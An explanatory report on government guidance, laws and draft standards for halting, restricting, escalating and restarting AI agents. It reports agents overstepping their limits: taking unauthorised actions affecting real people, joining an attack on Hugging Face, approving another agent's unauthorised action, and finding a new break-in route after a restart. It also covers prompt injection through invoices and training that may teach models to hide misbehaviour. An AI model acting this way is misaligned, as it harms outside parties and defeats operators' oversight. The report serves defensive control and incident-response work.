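The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026, for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. The guidance isn't law, and the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the six agencies, encourages organisations to adopt the recommended measures but doesn't require them to.

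The agencies' most cautious recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. An operator who followed it strictly wouldn't let the invoice agent release payments. The agencies still give detailed advice on high-impact actions, presumably because they expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

They recommend monitoring that can pause an agent when it breaks a rule or departs from its usual behaviour, though they don't use the term "circuit breaker". They also suggest limits on resource use that interrupt long-running tasks. Under this guidance, operators should reduce an agent's autonomy after failures, as well as restricting permissions automatically. Agents should never change their own permissions, and anything they delegate without approval needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

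The advice on escalation is more specific. It says the designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. This is sensible given how badly the models in Kaddour and colleagues' tests judged their own work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead, a rule that would have stopped the patching agent in their own example.

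The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. The agents' approval may add little, since one agent in the July incident approved another's unauthorised action. To get a useful second opinion, an operator would need at least to run the approving agent on a different model and prevent the two agents from communicating.

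The agencies say less about restarting an agent. They recommend testing recovery procedures in advance, keeping earlier versions so that the operator can return to one that worked, and increasing autonomy in stages. They don't set out the checks an operator should complete before restarting an agent.

Until standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That is enough to decide some cases, such as whether an operator should accept slower payments in exchange for safer ones. But it doesn't help with the overheating vehicle, where resilience and containment require different actions.

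### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another of the six agencies, also published its own advice on August 20. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the advice followed a government-backed safety assessment in July, which found 19 instances across 10 evaluation runs of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the advice is for people who design and operate systems in organisations of every size, including public bodies.

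According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model. An operator may need to do both, because an agent cut off from the model can't make new decisions, but a script it has already started can keep running. Cutting off the network stops that script from reaching outside systems, such as a bank's.

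The NCSC also recommends that a named person take responsibility for each agent's operations, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. This addresses Kopko's complaint about escalation paths that don't lead to anyone. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. Organisations shouldn't rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, because an agent may get around them.

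None of this is binding, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

Japan's AI-IRS, which covers the response to AI incidents, warns that suspending a whole system can be excessive. An operator can heed this warning and still follow the NCSC's advice if each agent has its own credentials, because the operator can then halt one agent and leave the others running.

### The US practices for training and evaluation

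*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives the most detailed official advice on stopping and restarting agents. Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on October 16. According to ExecutiveGov, its full title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices don't depend on an agent being smarter than people.

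The ten practices are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. OpenAI's July evaluations are the kind of work the agencies meant to cover.

#### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or ability to oversee the agent. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders, according to lawyer Frances Green in the National Law Review. They define a near-miss as an event that carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control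 incident but stops short of one.

The invoice agent tried to forward an email to an outside address, which would have changed Acme's bank details. If the agent was following hidden instructions in the email, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so it wouldn't be a control incident. If the agent chose this route by itself because the supplier database was down, the action was uninstructed, and it would probably count as a near-miss because the harness blocked it. The accounts manager can't know at 10:05 which it was, but she should contain the agent either way. The distinction matters more later, when the company decides what to report and what to fix.

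The definition suits a laboratory that wants to know whether its model misbehaves without outside influence. It is less useful for a company whose agent reads invoices from strangers, because hidden instructions in those invoices are one of the main dangers. That company would still need ordinary cybersecurity procedures to handle attacks made through its agent.

#### Stopping

The agencies recommend that operators automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. Operators then revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the environments it compromised and remove anything that would let it return, such as a hidden communication channel. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows why pausing similar agents matters.

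According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators also need a shutdown policy that covers failed controls and monitors that are down or have been tampered with. Such a policy is easier to justify in an evaluation than in most deployments, because nobody outside the laboratory depends on an agent being tested.

#### Restarting

Green's summary of the restart checks is roughly as follows:

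1. Rebuild the system from versions known to be clean, including the model's weights, the harness's code and the tools' settings.
2. Fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
4. Verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write a report on what happened.

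Senior leaders also have to be satisfied with the level of risk before the work resumes.

These checks are much stricter than a circuit breaker's trial call, but a restart can still go wrong, as OpenAI's did in July. Replaying the July 5 break-in would have tested a route OpenAI already knew about, but the agents found a different one. The agencies recommend designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and having people and AI systems attack those controls before anyone relies on them. Such testing would be just as useful before a restart.

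An operator can replay an incident in two ways. Sending the recorded tool calls through the new controls shows whether the controls would block them. Putting the agent back in the same situation shows whether it still misbehaves, but a single run can easily mislead. Participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. Suppose the invoice agent still tries to get round a refusal in 20% of runs, independently each time. It would behave well in a single replay 80% of the time, and the operator would need 14 clean runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%, since

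0.8^14 ≈ 4.4%.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies want the operator to avoid a recovery that reinforces the wrong behaviour. For instance, penalising only the attempts that the monitor caught might train the model to hide its attempts rather than stop making them.

#### Who is missing, and whether "voluntary" will last

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect organisations harmed by other people's agents. By his count, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He also points out that the practices recommend monitoring the model, harness, computer and network, but don't list the identities and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security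 monitoring, but the criticism is fair. The bank's own record of what an agent did with its credentials is useful evidence because the agent can't easily alter it.

Green predicts, plausibly, that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could affect contracts, insurance and lawsuits. Her claim that the practices are the government's first effort to advise on the risks of agents is wrong, because the NSA and CISA had already co-written the joint guidance in May. The practices leave existing legal duties in place, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA.

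### NIST's unfinished work on deployed agents

NIST's other projects are more relevant to a company that uses agents than to one that trains them, but they are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has not yet asked operators to do anything under the initiative.

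The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) followed on October 27 with ten principles, shaped in part by more than 600 responses.

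Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes guidance under which each agent has its own identity, separate from the people it works for and linked to whoever launched it. Under the principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should get involved as the stakes rise. The operator should also keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't change.

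These principles would make a safe mode much easier to enforce, because the operator could revoke one agent's access without affecting anyone else's. They also separate an agent's permissions from its decisions, so the agent can't expand its permissions by arguing that it needs them. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with working examples.

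NIST doesn't regard human approval as a complete answer. An August post in the same series warns of approval fatigue, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. The invoice agent's plan might list 12 invoices, the amounts and the existing accounts. The manager would review one list instead of 12 prompts, and the harness would refuse any other payment. This helps only if she reads the list carefully, because the agent would pay a bad entry without asking her again.

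On November 2, NIST published IR 8621, a report on its May workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announcement says the event drew more than 400 participants. They discussed why isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can act through several connected services, and called for containment based on the agent's permissions. For the invoice agent, that means withdrawing its access to the bank, the email system and the supplier database, wherever it is running.

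The report also describes planned changes to SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would be especially useful for behavioural failures. NIST has set no deadlines. A separate NIST report, AI 800-4, examines obstacles to monitoring AI systems after deployment, which matter for any breaker that trips on an agent's behaviour.

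Some of this work aims to keep services running as well as to contain failures. In *AI Incident Management*, slides from the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the federal AI Action Plan's goal of minimising the effect on critical services when AI systems fail. An agency could not achieve this by recommending only that agents be stopped.

### Other standards and frameworks

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI systems in general. It is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory. It requires developers and operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, and to maintain and test plans for incidents and recovery. These requirements support a safe mode, but the standard doesn't require one.

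Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is also voluntary but more specific to agents. It recommends limiting the tools an agent can use, requiring human approval at important points, and preparing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also warns that reviewers may trust an agent too much, which the experiments on approval prompts confirm.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a voluntary guide for developers from a non-profit software security group, lists risks and suggests defences. It recommends circuit breakers to stop failures from spreading between agents. For agents that have gone wrong themselves, it recommends kill switches, revoked credentials and quarantine, with a person's approval required before they return to service.

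Amazon's Agentic AI Lens comes closest to recommending all three patterns together. It includes advice on automatic cutoffs, with threshold values, and on chains of fallbacks. This is a vendor's advice to its customers, and AWS sells services they could use to follow it.

At the NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages AWS's team for customers' security incidents, advised organisations to document before an incident how each system degrades, what they can isolate without breaking production, and what could happen if they do nothing. The accounts team can probably manage for a day without "release payment". If the supplier database also serves the warehouse, taking it offline could stop deliveries, so it is better to block the invoice agent's access and leave the database running.

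### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is for. The Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use but does not list paying suppliers, so the invoice agent would normally fall outside these requirements, however much money it handles.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". If an agent sorts emergency calls, a button that only ended the process could leave callers waiting in a queue that nobody was reading. To halt in a safe state, the system would have to send those calls to human dispatchers, and the provider would need to design for that in advance.

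Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" leaves the method open, so a provider could use, for example, a smaller set of tools, a second model, or an older system without a language model.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to believe it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider and the authorities. An escalation protocol that sends alerts to a junior employee who can't stop the system would be hard to reconcile with the oversight requirement.

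The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as emergency calls, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. A company that deploys such a system in December 2026 therefore has about a year or more to comply.

In the United States, the titles of the AI Kill Switch bill, the Stop Rogue AI bill and the AI Emergency Button bill all suggest a complete shutdown, and none of the bills is binding unless it becomes law. A shutdown order under Lieu and Moran's kill-switch proposal could end a dangerous incident, but a hospital or bank that relied on the model would still need its own plan for operating without it.

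### The documents and the three patterns

| Document | Circuit breaker | Safe-mode tools | Escalation to a person | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Monitoring that can pause an agent | Automatic limits on permissions, with partial functionality after a failure | Approval for high-impact actions, and a stop when uncertain | No |
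| UK NCSC's interim advice | Immediate halt, including network and model access | Access limited to the task in normal use | A named person who can intervene | No |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Automatic shutdown of the affected run, and a pause for similar agents | Permission limits, checked before a restart | Senior leaders accept the risk before a restart | No |
| NIST's identity principles from Booth | Revocable access | Minimal, temporary permissions | People get involved as the stakes rise | No |
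| ETSI EN 304 223 | Incident and recovery plans | Permissions limited to what the system needs | Human oversight | Only through a contract or law |
| Singapore's framework | Ways to take an agent offline | Limits on tools | Approval at important points | No |
| OWASP's list | Circuit breakers, kill switches and quarantine | Minimal permissions | Approval before an agent returns | No |
| AWS's Agentic AI Lens | Automatic cutoff for each external dependency | A reduced mode in the chain of fallbacks | A person at the end of the chain | No |
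| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A way to halt in a safe state | Resilience required, method left open | Oversight by people with training and authority | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

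## What would a standard version of each pattern have to specify?

An operator who follows every official document on AI agents still has to decide alone what counts as a failure, which tools to leave on and who can restart the agent. A standard could settle some of these questions, but developers don't yet agree on the terms for them.

A standard circuit breaker would have to define "half-open", because the term is already used in two ways. In negiadventures' developer's guide, *Circuit Breakers for AI Agents That Touch Real Systems*, a half-open breaker is testing whether a failed tool works again, which is the usual meaning. In The Agentic Stack's *The Agentic Circuit Breaker*, a half-open agent has reduced autonomy, so it might draft a refund but not issue it until a support lead approves. If a company uses both kinds of refund agent and its dashboard shows both as half-open, an employee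 who knows only the second meaning will assume that neither can issue a refund without approval. But the agent with the ordinary breaker may be about to issue a real refund to test whether the payment service has recovered.

### What is missing

| Element | How current designs differ | What a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Names of states | MI9 has four levels of containment, and Ruan proposes three | What each state allows, and whether work in progress continues |
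| Trip conditions | AWS's example counts calls over 60 seconds, while HiveMind counts the last 20 requests | What counts as a failure, over what period, and the minimum number of calls |
| Safe-mode subset | Some designs keep only read-only tools, while others allow small or reversible changes | How to classify tools, and what every safe mode must include |
| Escalation message | Each agent framework has its own format | The required fields, including what happens if nobody answers |
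| Authority to reset | A timer resets some breakers, and a person has to reset others | Who can lift each restriction, and what record they leave |
| Tests | Each research group uses its own tasks and scores | Common faults, drills and measures |

A rule such as "trip after five failures" has to define a failure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional Tasks extension, which lets a tool work in the background while the agent checks on its progress. The extension reserves the status "failed" for protocol-level errors. If a bank's payment tool replies normally but reports that it couldn't make the payment, the task's status is "completed", with an error flag inside the result. A breaker that counts only failed tasks would not trip even if the tool reported this error for every payment.

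The right threshold also varies from tool to tool. In negiadventures' sample settings, a tool that writes to GitHub is blocked for three minutes after two failures, while a tool that fetches web pages is blocked for 20 seconds after five failures. That makes sense because a repeated write can do more damage than a repeated read.

A fixed list of safe tools would be even harder to agree on, because different agents need different tools. An overheating vehicle's safe mode should include "reduce power", but that tool would be irrelevant to an agent that processes invoices. Standardising how developers describe tools would be more practical. MCP already lets them label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems, but these labels are optional hints that may be wrong. A standard could require someone to check them. It could also require every safe mode to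 include a few functions that the harness performs itself, such as saving the agent's state and alerting a person.

### What agents can signal today

Any program that sends work to an agent needs to know when the agent is in a reduced mode. OpenIntent, which develops software for coordinating agents, describes how a coordinator can't tell whether an agent that disappears is slow or dead until a time limit expires, which may take minutes or hours. An agent in a reduced mode could be more confusing, because it still answers.

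Neither MCP nor Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating tasks between agents, has a standard signal to show that an agent is degraded, restricted or suspended. The table lists the closest signals in MCP's July 2026 revision (summarised in Model Context Protocol, 2026), the Tasks extension, and version 1 of A2A (documented in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*).

| Protocol | States and notices | What a restricted agent or tool server could do |
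|---|---|---|
| MCP | A result is "complete" or "input required", and servers can announce that their list of tools has changed | Remove a tool from the list, without giving a reason |
| MCP Tasks extension | Working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled | Ask for input before continuing a task |
| A2A | Submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, input required, authentication required, rejected, unspecified | Reject a task and explain why in free text |

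Removing a tool from an MCP server's list is a weak way to restrict an agent. The harness may keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, so it could still offer "release payment" to the model after the server has withdrawn it. The July revision also stops servers from varying the list between connections, so a server can't shorten it only for a suspicious connection. The revision also removed MCP's "ping" message, which was a simple way to check that the other side was responding.

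An A2A agent in safe mode can reject a payment task with a message such as "Payments unavailable until 3 p.m." A person would understand this, but a program couldn't reliably tell whether to wait or try another agent. The agent's card, a file that describes its skills, has no field for its current condition.

Both protocols allow optional extensions, so developers could add such a signal without changing the core. It might include the agent's state, the functions it has lost and the time of the next review. The harness should send the signal, because a misbehaving agent could report that it is healthy. Outsiders should see fewer details than the operator, or a fraudster could learn which invoice triggered the alarm.

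### Drafts at the IETF

Several people have drafted more specific signals and submitted them to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's core protocols. Anyone can submit a draft, but it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, and few people may ever use the signals it proposes.

*Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026) proposes a common escalation message. It must identify the task, include the context the recipient needs to act, and give one of five reasons, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unavailable resource. The sender should also state the priority, and may name a recipient and a deadline. The task then stays paused until someone resolves it.

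This would suit the invoice agent but not the overheating vehicle, because the message has no field for what to do if the deadline passes. The recipient can also be another agent with more authority, so a record of an escalation doesn't prove that a person saw it.

Hood has separate commands for pausing one session and for taking an agent out of service, but both result in the status "suspended". Other developers use the word differently. In OpenIntent's *RFC-0025* (2026), which is not an IETF document despite its name, a suspended task is waiting for a person's input. In *Agent Lifecycle*, vendor documentation from GDP Labs, a suspended agent can't delegate work, but its existing access tokens work until they expire. The same applies to a revoked agent, even though GDP Labs calls revocation a "permanent kill switch". If a log shows that someone suspended the invoice agent at 10:04, an auditor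 can't tell from that word alone whether the agent could still make payments at 10:05.

*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) sets strict rules for suspension but doesn't list it among the agent's eight lifecycle states. If two or more warning signs, such as forbidden tool calls and unusually fast spending, appear within 60 seconds, the software must suspend the agent immediately. The agent can't resume by itself when a timer runs out, and the log must identify the person who authorised its return.

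The missing state could lead a supervising program to restart a suspended agent that has stopped replying. Under Larsson's rules, the supervisor regularly checks each agent's health, treats a missing reply as a failure, and starts to recover or terminate the agent. Larsson's draft expired in October 2026.

*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026) covers agents that manage telecommunications networks. Wu writes that people outside an agent's framework have no standard way to order an intervention and receive a guaranteed response, and that most current methods either let the agent run or kill it. Wu wants a wider range of responses, including narrowing the agent's scope, saving a checkpoint and rolling back, but does not propose a protocol.

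### Standards in other fields

US stock exchanges standardise the thresholds and lengths of market-wide trading halts in rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approves. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal session. Trading firms decide how to manage their own orders and risks around a halt. Brokers that give clients access to the market must limit the orders they send, but they choose the limits.

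One set of numbers can work here because every exchange follows the same index and a 15-minute pause usually does little harm. But regulators can still choose bad numbers, as China did in January 2016 when it introduced breakers at 5% and 7%. The thresholds were so close that a halt at 5% gave investors a reason to sell before the market reached 7%. The breakers ended trading early on two of their first four days, and the regulator suspended them.

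Engineers of automated vehicles standardised the goal rather than the method. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Responsibility for reaching that condition depends on the level of automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 the vehicle must be able to reach it by itself. The manufacturer decides where and how the vehicle stops, which might be at the roadside for a minor fault or in the middle of a lane for a serious one.

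The right choice depends on facts that a definition can't supply. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another car knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is often safer than blocking traffic, but the software hadn't recognised that she was under the car.

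The closest precedent for AI agents is ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification from 2024 on keeping automated AI systems controllable. It provides a common framework for observing a system's state, transferring control and checking that the transfer works. It also covers the resources a transfer uses and the uncertainty during it. Organisations still have to decide who takes control, when and how quickly. The framework could help the accounts team plan how the manager takes over a payment, but the team would have to set the two-hour deadline itself.

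AI agents are more like vehicles than stock exchanges. They have no single measure equivalent to a share index, and a pause that is harmless for one agent may be dangerous for another.

### How to test conformance

A common definition is useful only if someone can check that a product follows it. For circuit breakers, a tester could inject temporary and permanent faults of the kinds MCP-Injector produces and see whether the breaker opens and closes according to the operator's settings. The test should include tasks that appear to be complete but contain errors.

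Homeland Security Newswire describes a stand-down drill in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The drill has to involve agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what they do together.

Suppose a company runs a drill with its 40 invoice agents on a copy of the bank's system. The tester gives the order to stop while some payments are in progress and some agents have delegated work to sub-agents. The tester then tries every credential, including the sub-agents', and watches the bank's records long enough to catch scheduled payments. At least one agent should have instructions to ignore the order, because otherwise the drill may test only whether the agents obey.

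The agents' replies aren't enough to show that work has stopped. Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work. The agent's side may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request. An operator could therefore have an acknowledgement while a payment is still in progress, with no record of which task the payment belongs to.

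Recovery needs its own tests. In one, the tester cuts the connection after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent gets the reply. MCP's July revision requires the client to resend a lost request under a new request ID, so the bank needs a separate token to recognise the repeat. The system passes if the supplier gets paid exactly once. In another, the restricted agent tries to lift its own restriction, first with its own credentials and then with an old approval. Both attempts should fail.

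The table defines five measures and gives made-up results for a drill. A hijacked invoice agent makes its first fraudulent payment at 10:00:00, and the breaker trips at 10:00:20. The last fraudulent payment goes through at 10:00:50 because a sub-agent has its own credential.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | Time from the first harmful action to the last one that takes effect | 50 seconds |
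| Actions completed after the trip | Number of harmful or forbidden actions that take effect after the breaker trips | 3 payments |
| Share of safe work finished | Safe tasks finished in the reduced mode, divided by the number finished in the same time without a fault | 90 of 120, or 75% |
| False trips | Trips per 1,000 sessions without a fault, measured separately | 4 |
| Time to a human decision | Time from the alert to a decision by someone with authority | Median of 12 minutes, with 2 of 20 alerts unanswered |

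A standard would have to specify when each timer starts. A vendor that timed containment from when the breaker tripped would report 30 seconds instead of 50. Testers also need to decide before the drill which tasks are safe, or a vendor could leave out the ones its agent didn't finish.

No single measure is enough. An agent that shuts down at every alarm may contain harm quickly but finish no safe work, and one that never trips will complete fraudulent tasks along with the safe ones. A quick human decision is worth little if the reviewer approved the request without reading it, so the drill should include some requests that reviewers should reject.

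A few successful drills prove little, as with replays of an incident. To show with 95% confidence that an order to stop works at least 99% of the time, the operator would need 299 drills without a failure, since 0.99^299 ≈ 5%. That is practical only if software runs most of the drills. Testers should also vary the faults and keep some of them secret, so that vendors can't build a product that passes only the published tests.

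### Standardise now, or wait?

Standards are useful in practice because companies will use agents from several vendors. If 12 agent frameworks each need a connection to 12 monitoring products, developers have to build 144 connections. With a shared interface they need only 24, one for each framework and one for each product. An operator could then stop or restrict all its agents with the same command, and an auditor could compare their logs.

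At an IETF meeting in July 2026, one engineer made a similar complaint about the custom code needed to link dozens of agent frameworks. According to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), participants supported forming a working group on agent communication by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but they rejected the proposed scope as written, 124 to 38. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until others had produced a proof of concept, then deciding which gaps to fill.

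The technology is changing fast. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project calls its July revision the largest since launch. That revision removed the protocol's sessions eight months after the previous version, so a stop command built around sessions would already need a redesign. Changes to A2A since 2025 include new names for its main commands and task states, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The MCP project has since promised to keep outdated features for at least 12 months before removing them, which makes the protocol a safer basis for a standard than it was.

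Fixed thresholds are also easy to exploit. If every invoice agent's circuit breaker tripped after five suspicious payments, a fraudster would send four. Nobody, including AWS, has published good evidence for particular thresholds, so putting numbers in a standard would make them look better supported than they are.

These arguments are strong against common thresholds but weaker against common names, messages and tests. A standard could define "suspended" and require every escalation message to state what happens if nobody answers, without requiring a hospital and an online shop to wait the same number of minutes. It could also include a few rules that shouldn't depend on the setting, such as a ban on agents lifting their own restrictions.

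An operator could set a breaker to trip after 1,000 failures and still conform to the standard. The standard should therefore require operators to show their thresholds to auditors and give customers the test results. A customer could then see that 400 payments went through before the breaker tripped, even if nobody had broken a rule.

Common numbers could come later, for narrow uses. SAE first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. Six years later, a United Nations regulation set a time limit for one kind of system, which keeps a car in its lane on a motorway. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. A single figure works because all these cars do much the same job. Companies whose agents pay invoices might eventually agree on a similar figure for unanswered alerts.

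An optional extension to MCP or A2A would be a sensible place to start. Tasks were an experimental part of MCP's core until July 2026, when its developers moved them to an extension to gain more experience with them. They intend to return Tasks to the core once the design is stable and widely used. Developers could test a signal for restricted agents in the same way. The proposed IETF group may not do this work, because its draft charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour. Pamela Dingle suggested that the charter might also be missing revocation, since sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.
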